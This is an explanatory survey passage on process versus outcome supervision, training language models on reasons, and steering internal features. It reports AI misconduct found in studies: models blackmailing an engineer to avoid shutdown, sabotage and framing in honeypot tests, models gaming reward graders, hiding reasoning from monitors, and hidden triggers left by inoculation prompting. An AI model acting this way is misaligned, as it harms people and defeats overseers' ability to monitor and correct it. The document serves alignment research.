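Lightman and colleagues (2023) found that process supervision worked clearly better on MATH, a collection of harder problems. They gathered about 800,000 human step labels, roughly 80 times as many as Uesato's team, and released them as the PRM800K data set. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative sample of the test problems. They also found that active learning, in which a program selects the solutions worth labeling, made process supervision significantly more efficient.

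The larger number of labels may explain part of the difference, and the harder problems probably explain some of the rest. *ProcessBench* (2024) is a collection of 3,400 solutions by language models in which people marked the earliest wrong step, if there was one. It shows how often a right answer hides a wrong step:

| Source of the problems | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step |
|---|---|
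| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

On GSM8K, a right answer is good evidence of sound reasoning, so step labels add little. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, more than half of the solutions with right answers contain faulty reasoning, and outcome labels mark them as correct. The solutions were written by models from 2024 or earlier, and current models may make fewer such errors on the same problems. But the share of right-answer solutions with faulty reasoning rose with difficulty for all the models tested, so current models may make these errors on harder problems instead.

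### Errors in human step labels

Finding the wrong step in someone else's solution is difficult, and annotators often disagree. In Uesato and colleagues' evaluation, two annotators judged each solution. For the model trained on final answers with a majority vote, at least one annotator found a wrong step in 31.7% of the solutions, but both did in only 7.9%. They therefore disagreed on three quarters of the solutions that either of them faulted. For the solutions chosen by the process reward model, the figures were 6.5% and 0.5%, or about 13 solutions and one. The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is therefore much smaller than the disagreement between annotators.

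The raffle example suggests why annotators disagree. The equation 16/64 = 1/4 is true, so an annotator who checks only the arithmetic will approve the step, while one who reads the justification will reject it.

Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their step labels, either because an annotator disagreed too often with others or because the problem was ambiguous. This filtering removes careless work but leaves any error that most annotators share.

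### Errors in automatic step labels

Because human step labels are expensive, researchers often estimate them from outcomes. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method that judges a step by whether a model can still reach the right answer from it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, gives the general form. A model continues the solution $N$ times from step $t$, and the step's score is the fraction of continuations whose final answer $v_i$ matches the reference answer $v^*$:

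$$\hat q_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[v_i = v^*].$$

This estimate has both random and systematic errors. Suppose a step is sound, but the problem is so hard that only 10% of continuations succeed. With eight continuations, there is a 43% chance that all of them fail and the step looks wrong. With 64, the chance drops to about 0.1%, so sampling more continuations largely removes the random error.

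In the raffle example, the invalid step gets a nearly perfect score whether there are eight continuations or 8,000, because crossing out the sixes leaves the correct fraction and nearly every continuation will then arrive at 25%. *R-PRM* (2025) similarly notes that such estimates inevitably introduce bias as well as noise, and that they require a lot of computation.

A language model can also read the steps and judge them directly. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) combines such a judge with sampled continuations. According to *R-PRM*, this combination helps reduce the noise. In the raffle example, the judge could mark the crossing out as an error even though every continuation succeeds. But it may miss the same subtle errors as the model it is grading, especially if both were trained on similar data.

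These weaknesses showed up when researchers tested reward models on *ProcessBench*. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that existing process reward models generally did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. They often found errors less reliably than general language models prompted to criticize each step, and often did worse than a process reward model trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Human labels may therefore transfer better to unfamiliar problems, although PRM800K was also larger and more complex than the other training sets. The tested models are all old now, and today's general models are far better at reading mathematics.

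Another approach replaces the judge with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attaches a check to each type of operation, based on the kind of input and output the operation should have. The check needs no annotators, and fluent wording cannot influence it. But crossing out the sixes turns one fraction into another, so a check of this kind could pass that step. Even a program that verified the equation would pass the step, because the equation is true and only the reason for it is wrong.

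### Whether outcome labels need more data

In Xu and colleagues' example of five steps with ten options each, pass-or-fail feedback could require 100,000 attempts, while feedback that located the first wrong step required about 50. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that the gap is much smaller under standard assumptions about the training data. Learning from outcomes then requires more data than learning from steps by at most a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps. If that factor were the square of the number of steps, it would be 100 for a ten-step solution, whereas ten steps with ten options each allow ten billion possible solutions.

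The main assumption is coverage, meaning that the data must include the kinds of steps a good solution would take, and often enough. A simple case shows why this can make up for missing step labels. Suppose the first step is A or B, the second is C or D, and each step adds a fixed amount to the final score. If AC scores 2, AD and BC score 1, and BD scores 0, then A must be worth one point more than B, and C one point more than D. The learner can work out the value of each step from the final scores alone. With five steps and ten options for each, there are only 50 such values to estimate.

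Xu and colleagues' learner lacks this coverage because it starts by guessing, and only one sequence in 100,000 passes. A trained language model that already solves some of the problems comes much closer to having it.

Jia and colleagues also prove that a quantity called the advantage can serve as an optimal process reward when a learner can check answers or sample continuations. A step's advantage is how much it changes the chance of eventual success. If a model would succeed 60% of the time before a step and 90% after it, the step's advantage is 0.3. Human step labels are then unnecessary in principle, and Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap between step and outcome supervision in experiments probably comes from the training algorithms, not from outcomes containing too little information.

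The theorem doesn't rule out that step labels could save data in practice, since a factor of 100 matters to anyone paying for examples. A fair comparison also has to count the judgments each method requires. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses the example of a legal compliance assistant that reasons in 12 steps. Process supervision then takes 12 judgments per case, while outcome supervision takes one.

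More importantly, these results are about getting high rewards, and a model can earn a reward for the final answer even if its steps are unsound. Crossing out the sixes has a positive advantage if it makes the model more likely to reach 25%. The theory is consistent with the 2022 experiment, in which the two kinds of training gave similar answers but different rates of faulty reasoning.

### Training on answers that a program can check

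Since then, developers have relied heavily on grading outcomes. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the common way to produce a reasoning model. Developers first train it on long examples of written reasoning, then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and no human grades the steps.

The cost of step labels is one reason. Another is that a process reward model is a trained network with errors that another model can learn to exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step scores can raise them without reasoning any better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that if the scores favor steps that merely look plausible, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Ye and Benton saw the same problem with stories, when the writer learned to please the grader but not the expert. Choosing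 among 96 finished solutions exploits the reward model's errors less than thousands of rounds of training do, so a process reward model can be good enough for choosing solutions but not for training.

A program that compares final answers is much harder to fool than a grader of reasoning steps, but it doesn't discourage shortcuts that happen to work. Some methods therefore combine answer checks with step grades. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a method for writing code that rewards good reasoning only if the finished program is correct, so a persuasive but wrong solution earns nothing. When the program is correct, though, the model can still earn more reward by making its reasoning look better than it is, and these are the cases where the step grades were supposed to help.

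Another method in the survey, PRIME, derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating the reward model on new solutions. It uses no human step labels, so it cannot add human knowledge of valid reasoning.

Experiments on mathematics may also understate the value of process supervision. Uesato and colleagues expect process and outcome feedback to differ more on tasks where bad behavior can earn a good score. For example, an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction might gradually steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead grade each action on its merits, a later change in what users want does not raise the grade of the action that caused it, so training does not encourage the manipulation. The 2022 experiment did not test this, since word problems give a model no opportunity to manipulate users.

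### When the written steps do not produce the answer

A step label can correct a model's reasoning only if the written step helps produce the answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of a language model's reasoning happens in its activations and that the written steps may not represent it.

Suppose the model has memorized from its training data that 16/64 is 25%, and it crosses out the 6s only because solutions usually contain a middle step. An annotator rejects that step, and training teaches the model to write "divide both numbers by 16" instead. The text is now correct, but the answer still comes from memory. Similarly, the network penalized for its sensitivity to a patch kept the penalty low but still used the patch.

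One test of faithfulness is to change a written step and see whether the answer changes to match. If someone replaces 1/4 with 1/5 and the model still answers 25%, the step did not determine the answer. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) finds that larger models follow their written steps more, regardless of their training after pretraining. This is encouraging for process supervision, because correcting a step should have more effect on a larger model's answer.

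Written reasoning can also be useful evidence without being a complete record. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well monitors can catch a system doing something undesirable. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors can generally, though not perfectly, do this by reading the reasoning of the most capable models, and that longer reasoning is usually more informative. Reading the reasoning also worked better than watching only the model's actions.

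### Reasoning that models no longer write down

A model may not need the steps it writes, even if it follows them. AISI, the UK government institute that tests new models before their release, has measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best of the models tested before it had managed only six-minute problems. A 40-minute problem can involve a long chain of steps, and an annotator would see none of them if the model wrote only its answer.

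These tests prevent models from writing out their reasoning, so they show what a model can do without written steps, not how much reasoning it leaves out in ordinary use. But they undermine the assumption that a model must have used the steps it wrote to answer a difficult question. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these results, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

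Better pretraining seems to be one cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without writing out their steps when their base model has lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next piece of text. Some changes to a network's architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so developers cannot easily avoid this effect while continuing to improve their models.

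Models are also gaining control over what they write in their reasoning. When AISI told them to leave out specified content, recent models did so better than earlier ones, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI doesn't report how often models leave content out without being told to. OpenAI finds that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control.

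The effect of training on written reasoning therefore depends on what the training rewards. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* presents more informative reasoning as a possible side effect of rewarding only checkable answers. In contrast, training that targets the written reasoning itself can change what the reasoning shows without changing the model's behavior. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers of the most capable models consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

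Some of the damage appears to be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a training method that substantially restored the usefulness of written reasoning in models where the researchers had deliberately degraded it. The method also made the reasoning of ordinary models a better guide to their behavior on three safety benchmarks. It uses no labels for good or bad behavior and no feedback from a monitor, so training gives the model no information about which monitor to evade. Process supervision lacks this protection because it rewards the model for writing whatever its grader approves of.

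## Experiments that train language models on the reasons for an answer

Developers can put good reasons into a model's training text instead of grading the reasons the model gives. The model then learns to write such reasons as it learns to write anything else, by predicting the text piece by piece.

A fair test trains two copies of a model on the same situations and the same right answers, gives the reasons to only one copy, and then tests both on situations unlike the training data. Suppose an office assistant learns from examples in which it refuses to backdate invoices. The refusals fit both the rule "never change the date on an invoice" and the rule "never help to deceive anyone about when something happened", and more refusals of this kind would not show which rule is intended. The rules differ on a request to correct a mistyped invoice date, which only the first forbids, and on a request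 to backdate a safety inspection, which only the second forbids. If each refusal in the training text also explains that a false date would mislead the tax office, the assistant has some evidence for the second rule before it receives either request.

### Explanations that single out a feature

In an early experiment, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues trained a software agent in a simulated room with four objects (*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, 2021). The agent earned a reward for picking the odd one out, such as the only green object among purple ones. In one version, the right object in training was always unique in color, shape and texture at once, so the agent could not tell from the reward which of these mattered. In the test, one object had a unique color, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture.

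During training, some agents also had to predict a short explanation that always named the same feature, such as shape. Agents without explanations mostly chose by color, the easiest feature to learn. Agents with explanations chose by the named feature more than 85% of the time, even though both groups were rewarded by the same rule and the test included no explanations. Predicting explanations changed which feature the agents relied on, as the penalty on corner pixels did in Ross and colleagues' experiment.

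The training did not specify how the agent should use the explanation. Lampinen and colleagues think that predicting the explanation leads the network to represent the feature named in it, which the agent can then use when it chooses. Agents learned to predict the explanations much sooner than they learned the tasks, which supports this view.

Extra text or extra information alone does not seem to account for the benefit of explanations. Agents gained nothing from explanations picked at random from other rooms, and agents that had to reconstruct the whole image but got no explanations did poorly. Supplying the explanation as an input did not help either, probably because a network can ignore an input more easily than something it has to predict.

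A program that always had access to the right answer generated the explanations. The agents also had to learn language from scratch, so they needed many repetitions of similar sentences. A language model would presumably need fewer.

### Fewer examples with a larger model's reasons

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, measured how much training on reasons reduces the number of examples a model needs. They had PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, write a reason for each answer, then trained T5, a 220-million-parameter model, on both the answers and the reasons. A tag at the start of each input indicated whether T5 should produce the answer or the reason. The training objective was a weighted sum of the two goals, an approach Just and colleagues later used with preferences. After training, T5 can give the answer without the reason.

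One question is how much more carpet someone needs for an 11-by-15-foot room if they already have 16 square feet. The answer is $(11\times15)-16$. PaLM's reason also includes the rule that area is length times width, which T5 would otherwise have to learn from many questions and answers.

On e-SNLI, a collection of natural language inference problems, the language model T5 did better when trained on 12.5% of the examples with reasons than on all of the examples without reasons. Training with reasons also outperformed training on all of the examples without them while using 75% fewer examples on a second inference collection, 25% fewer on commonsense questions, and 20% fewer on math word problems. Both versions of T5 learned from the same human answers, so the reasons account for the difference.

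The e-SNLI result is surprising because Katakkar and colleagues found that marked words did not help with inference. Unlike a mark on a word such as "water", a stated reason can express how two sentences relate, for example that a dog leaping off a boat is not drinking from a pond.

PaLM was also about 2,500 times the size of T5, so its reasons could contain a lot of information that T5 lacked. That may be why training on reasons helped here, while Hase and Bansal, according to Lampinen and colleagues, found no improvement from training models to predict explanations. The saving also provides little evidence about distribution shift, because Hsieh and colleagues trained and tested on the same collections.

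### Reasoning from written rules

OpenAI brought reasons into safety training with its o1 models. The usual methods use written safety rules only to decide which answers are acceptable, and the model never sees the rules themselves. It has to infer them from labeled examples, which OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) blames for poor data efficiency and badly placed boundaries between what a model refuses and what it allows. The alternative works as follows:

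1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety examples.
2. They give it a request together with the safety rules for that kind of request. The model reasons about the rules in writing and then answers.
3. A reward model that can see the rules scores the results, and the developers discard the weaker ones.
4. They delete the rules from the prompt and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone.
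5. They continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

Because the prompt leaves out the rules, the model can't look them up and can predict the reasoning only by learning what the rules are and when they apply. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends an encoded request for a payment method that the police cannot trace. The model decodes the request, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

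A grader judges the reasons once, when developers filter the examples. But as the Astral Codex Ten post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* points out, the developers avoided selecting on the written reasoning during reinforcement learning, when a model has the most opportunity to learn what its grader rewards.

OpenAI reports that o1 became better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) while refusing fewer harmless requests. OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those models differ from o1 in much more than safety training, and none of them reasoned at length before answering, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from learning the rules.

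Other work suggests that training on answers without reasons may be part of the problem. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) cites numerous studies in which models trained to respond to harmful requests with a plain "I'm sorry" failed against unfamiliar jailbreaks. A data set that includes reasons can be small. The one in *STAR-1* (2025) has only 1,000 examples, selected from about 41,000 requests paired with safety policies.

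*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) warns that a model that reasons only from code-like rules can become too strict or brittle. For example, a rule against explaining cyberattacks gives no guidance on how to answer someone who teaches network security. The paper therefore adds precedents for the model to reason from. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behavior in models trained with deliberative alignment back to their base models, which suggests that new reasoning does not erase what a model learned earlier.

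### Good conduct with brief and with full reasons

The most informative comparison comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2025 it published tests in which models from several companies sometimes chose to do serious harm when placed in fictional dilemmas. In one such test, called a honeypot, an AI learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, which it can use for blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used three honeypots, on blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

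They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, keeping only transcripts in which the AI did not take the harmful option. They then generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about the role of AI, avoid deception and leave final decisions to people. As in OpenAI's method, they deleted the instruction before training on these responses. The AI declined the harmful option in every response in both sets, but in the second set it spent more of each response explaining why.

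In a third data set, only the user faces a dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude gives advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should need less human approval.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
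| Dilemmas, harmful option declined | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas, declined with fuller reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with fuller reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action, in situations very similar to the test, removed only about a third of the misbehavior. When the examples included fuller reasons, training removed most of it. The advice data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas but used one twenty-eighth as much text.

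The 15% is not a true answer-only figure, because responses produced without the added instruction can still include brief reasons. In one of these transcripts, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats declines to sabotage a rival system because that "would compromise my integrity". The experiment therefore compares brief reasons with full ones, and the added instruction may also have changed other things about the responses.

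### What else could explain the improvement

Extra training text alone probably doesn't explain why fuller responses work better. When Kutasov and colleagues cut the data sets to 8,000 transcripts each and repeated some of the measurements, the results were similar. The advice data also had a tenth as many tokens as the dilemma data that left misbehavior at 15%.

Response quality is much harder to rule out as an explanation. To make the advice data, Claude wrote a response after being told to follow its constitution, Anthropic's written description of how Claude should think and behave. Claude then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. Training on responses without this rewriting reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 19%. Those responses were advice on ethical problems, so they almost certainly gave reasons too. Giving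 reasons was evidently not enough, and the rewriting could have improved the reasons, the advice itself or both. The evidence supports the claim that carefully written responses with good reasons work far better than ordinary ones that take the same action. This is narrower than Kutasov and colleagues' summary that the reasons matter more than the actions.

The model might also have learned only the style of ethical reasoning. Astral Codex Ten compares this risk to a history class in which students wrote a graded "reflection" on their homework and described careful research in original sources when they had used Wikipedia. But the tests score what the model does, so a change in tone alone would not have lowered the rates, even though the written reasons may not reflect what produced the action. A thoughtful style also does not by itself prevent blackmail. Models that chose it often reasoned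 about it first, and one called its plan "an ethical gray area" before concluding that its mission came first. After the advice training, a model in the same situation listed five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative and accepted the shutdown. Training on the same actions with equally polished but irrelevant reasons would be a better test, similar to the random explanations in the simulated rooms.

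Finally, the model may have recognized the test. It could not have read about these scenarios in pretraining, which ended before Anthropic published them. But it could still have learned to behave well in anything that resembles a honeypot, and training on the test-like dilemmas seems to have had this effect to some extent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. This is less of a concern for the advice data because it looks nothing like the tests. The model trained on that data also scored best overall on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior, ahead of both models trained on dilemmas.

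Kutasov and colleagues lowered misbehavior further by placing an instruction to be ruthless in front of well-behaved responses during training. The responses gave no better reasons than before, so better reasons don't explain the drop. Perhaps the model learned to behave well despite instructions to the contrary.

### Documents and stories about good conduct

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude misbehaved because its safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. They think that when Claude was given tools and put in a dramatic scenario, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name, which fits this explanation.

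Researchers trained models on documents that discuss the constitution and on stories about AIs that act in accordance with it. A story can include a character's reasons for a decision without a user asking for them. Training on a large collection of both reduced the rate of blackmail on one test from 65% to 19%, in models with much less safety training than Claude Sonnet 4. None of the stories was aimed at blackmail, and many only described difficult conversations. The benefit also lasted through later reinforcement learning, and developers tend to care more about that than about a low rate straight after fine-tuning.

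It is less clear that the reasons in the stories caused the training's effects. Kutasov and colleagues write that any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough. The trained models also gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had learned some of the constitution as facts about someone else.

### Broad improvement without supplied reasons

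Training can generalize widely even when nobody supplies the reasons. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction to OpenAI's ordinary reinforcement learning. The model practiced on realistic conversations and was rewarded for showing the traits, without first training on synthetic documents like Anthropic's. It did better than a model that had the same amount of training without these conversations, scoring higher on 44 of 53 benchmarks outside the training data, including tests of deception and of cheating on tasks. Training on health conversations alone also reduced such behavior in other areas.

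Broad generalization is therefore weaker evidence that the reasons made the difference. If rewards for good conduct in one area can improve conduct in another, then some of what Anthropic's advice data achieved may come from practicing good conduct in varied situations. Anthropic also found that adding descriptions of unused tools and more varied instructions to existing safety conversations made models improve faster on the honeypots, even though the users' requests stayed the same. But one of the traits that Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded was explaining one's own thinking, so their training also involved reasons. They also did not compare rewards alone with rewards plus written reasons, a comparison that would settle how much the reasons add.

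OpenAI is nonetheless moving toward teaching models reasons. On October 29, 2026, it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new Model Spec centers on five values, including care and faithfulness to human intent, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it drops much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI is also exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter, but it has not yet shown that these methods work. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) reports the company's statement that current models do not fully reflect the new document.

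The choice of examples could limit how much a model learns from such training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations lead to the same conclusion. If honesty, caution and the user's wishes all favor one answer, a model cannot learn from that example which of them should take priority when they conflict.

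### Who wrote the reasons

Almost none of the reasons in these experiments came from people. A program wrote them for the agents in the simulated rooms, and PaLM wrote them for T5. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasons for *STAR-1*, OpenAI's own reasoning model wrote those for deliberative alignment, and Claude wrote those used to train Claude. Hsieh and colleagues used PaLM's reasons even on e-SNLI, which includes explanations written by people, because human explanations are generally expensive to collect.

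People did write the safety rules and the constitution, which models then applied to thousands of cases. This is more like labeling "filibuster" once for a whole task than marking the relevant phrases in every review. If it works, it takes very little human time per example. But these experiments don't show whether reasons that people write case by case would help as much. Annotators can be wrong about why they made a particular choice, as Wu's switched answers suggest, and a model trained to reproduce their reasons would learn those errors too.

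A model's judgment has the same weakness. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 draft the advice scenarios because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehavior they were trying to remove. They also tried selecting the dilemma transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic used for ordinary preference training. The result was worse than the 15% they got by only checking that the AI had declined the harmful option. They believe the reward model was poor at recognizing good conduct in such situations.

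## Experiments that act on features inside a language model

The experiments described so far applied feature labels through a network's inputs or training text, because a network has no separate weight for a word like "puck". But a language model may represent hockey, gender or flattery in its activations. If a developer can find that representation, a person can label the concept itself, and the developer can act on the representation directly.

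### Finding a direction for a concept

A concept often corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, which lie farther along it when the concept is more strongly present. Researchers find such directions in several ways:

- They contrast prompts. For example, they tell the model to flatter the user in one set of conversations and to be frank in another. The direction is the average activation in the first set minus the average in the second.
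- They train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether a concept is present. This takes examples with labels for the concept.
- They train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection. This takes no labels, but someone then has to work out what each direction represents, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

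In the first case, a person describes the concept; in the second, they provide labeled examples; and in the third, they judge directions that software has already found.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model represents the concept. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) discusses the common criticism that a probe may learn the concept from its own training labels. To check, researchers scramble the activations or labels and train the probe again. If the retrained probe still predicts the concept, the original probe's success is weak evidence that the model represents it.

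### Removing the features that a person rejects

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tested human judgments of internal features on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. On a balanced test set, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its predictions matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

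Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. A program estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy and keeps the most important ones, in this case 67.
2. A person looks at the texts that activate each feature and the words it makes more likely, then decides whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers rejected 55, including features that promote words associated with women.
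3. The developer sets the rejected features to zero.
4. The developer can then retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous data.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Output labels only | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the one that the classifier labels least accurately among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. With 67 judgments and no biographies of male nurses or female professors, the classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data. The judgments were also accurate. Accuracy on profession was again 88.5% when Marks and colleagues instead removed the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set.

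The method depends on features that a person can understand. Marks and colleagues tried it with individual neurons but found essentially none they could interpret, so they abandoned that version.

The researchers judged the features themselves, and they knew that gender was the problem because they had built the data set. They did not report how long the judgments took. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an automated version of the test, in which a probe trained to predict the spurious signal selects the features to remove. That version is useful for comparing SAEs, but it requires labels for the spurious signal, which SHIFT was designed to work without.

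### How much feedback it takes to recover the features

In SHIFT, the SAE had already found the features before anyone judged them. Kumar (2025), in *The Complexity of Learning Sparse Superposed Features with Feedback*, studies how much feedback a learner would need to recover the features themselves. The teacher compares combinations of features, for example by stating that a mix of "tree" and "house" is more similar to a mix of "tree" and "lawn" than to one of "car" and "house". The learner looks for a matrix $\Phi$ that defines distances between combinations,

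$$d(x,y) = (x-y)^\top \Phi\,(x-y),$$

and agrees with everything the teacher has said. Suppose each combination has $p$ coordinates, but only $r$ independent directions affect the distances. If the teacher can choose any combinations, the number of comparisons needed is on the order of

$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2} + (p-r) - 1.$$

The proof reduces the comparisons to statements that two combinations are equally large, as measured by $\Phi$. Each statement gives one equation for the entries of $\Phi$. Specifying the sizes and overlaps of the $r$ directions that matter takes $r(r+1)/2$ numbers. Each of the other $p-r$ directions takes one statement that moving along it changes nothing. The learner needs one equation fewer than the sum of these because doubling every distance would leave all the comparisons the same. The total is $r(r+1)/2 + (p-r) - 1$, which is 15 for ten coordinates and four relevant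 directions, and 54 if all ten directions matter.

Kumar tested this on features from a language model that plays chess, with $p=4{,}096$ and $r=512$. After 134,912 pieces of feedback, the learner's matrix had a correlation of 0.94 with the true one. When the teacher had to use randomly sampled sparse combinations, the correlation was 0.72 after a million pieces of feedback and 0.96 after four million.

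The teacher in the experiment was a program with access to the true matrix. A person could not replace it, because the teacher must already know the features and state exact equalities. At three seconds each, the 134,912 comparisons would also take a person about 112 hours. It is far more practical to let software find the features in unlabeled text and ask people only which ones should count.

### Removing directions during fine-tuning

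SHIFT edits a classifier after training. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead removes unwanted directions while the model trains. One use is against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as dangerous sports advice, also becomes harmful on unrelated questions. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the procedure:

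1. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model and measures how its activations differ from the original's.
2. Software finds the main directions of difference.
3. A person or another model reads the texts that activate each direction most, and selects the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. The developer fine-tunes the original model on the same data while removing the selected directions from its activations.
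5. After training, the developer stops removing them.

If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unwanted directions of length one, the removal replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h - QQ^\top h.$$

This deletes whatever the model has written along those directions at that layer. Writing more there therefore doesn't help fit the training data, so the model has to learn to fit it in some other way. The method needs no examples of the unwanted behavior beyond the training data, but step 2 can find the behavior only if the fine-tuned copy has learned it.

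Riché and colleagues compared CAFT with other methods on nine tasks, each with one trait the model should learn and another it should not. In one task, the training data gave dangerous sports advice in French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming harmful in general. In most tasks, they found the directions using a model trained on about 5,000 separate examples of the unwanted trait. A language model then made up to 30 judgments per task (five directions in each of three layers, in both senses), so no person labeled any features.

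CAFT was not among the best methods on average. A simpler method, inoculation prompting, better balanced learning the wanted trait with avoiding the unwanted one. It adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts and removes it after training. During training, the model can fit the bad examples by following the instruction, which reduces the pressure to become harmful without it. But the method left hidden triggers. Telling the trained model that it was *not* a malicious, evil assistant could bring the harmful behavior back.

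One method used only outputs, penalizing the model for changing its answers to ordinary requests. It performed worst overall, even with its best setting for each task. The confidence intervals were wide, however. Riché and colleagues had also changed where CAFT gets its directions, so the original CAFT might rank differently.

### Adding the unwanted direction

Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a developer can extract one from a plain-language description of the trait. In Riché and colleagues' version, GPT-4.1 turns the description into five pairs of opposite instructions and writes 50 questions. The model being studied answers each question ten times under every instruction, producing 5,000 answers. Another model discards those that do not clearly show the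 trait or its opposite, and the vector is the difference between the average activations of the two remaining groups. A person only judges that the trait is unwanted and supplies no examples of it.

Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait, such as flattery, to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Suppose fitting a set of flattering answers requires the activations to move five units towards flattery. Ordinary training changes the weights to produce those five units, and the change remains. If the developer adds the five units during training, the weights don't have to change to produce them. Once the developer stops adding them, the model should be about as frank as before.

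The extraction works best when a model can produce the trait on request. In three of the nine tasks, the model could not do this reliably, for example because it refused to write hate speech, so Riché and colleagues had to accept weaker examples. Preventative steering still worked well in two of those three tasks.

A vector can also affect behavior other than the trait it is named after. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encourages hallucination, or making up facts. Without steering, the models scored between 89 and 100 out of 100 for hallucination. The table shows the effect of the strongest steering. An attack is a harmful request from HarmBench, a standard test, and it succeeds if the model complies.

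| Model | Hallucination score with steering | Successful attacks without steering | Successful attacks with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
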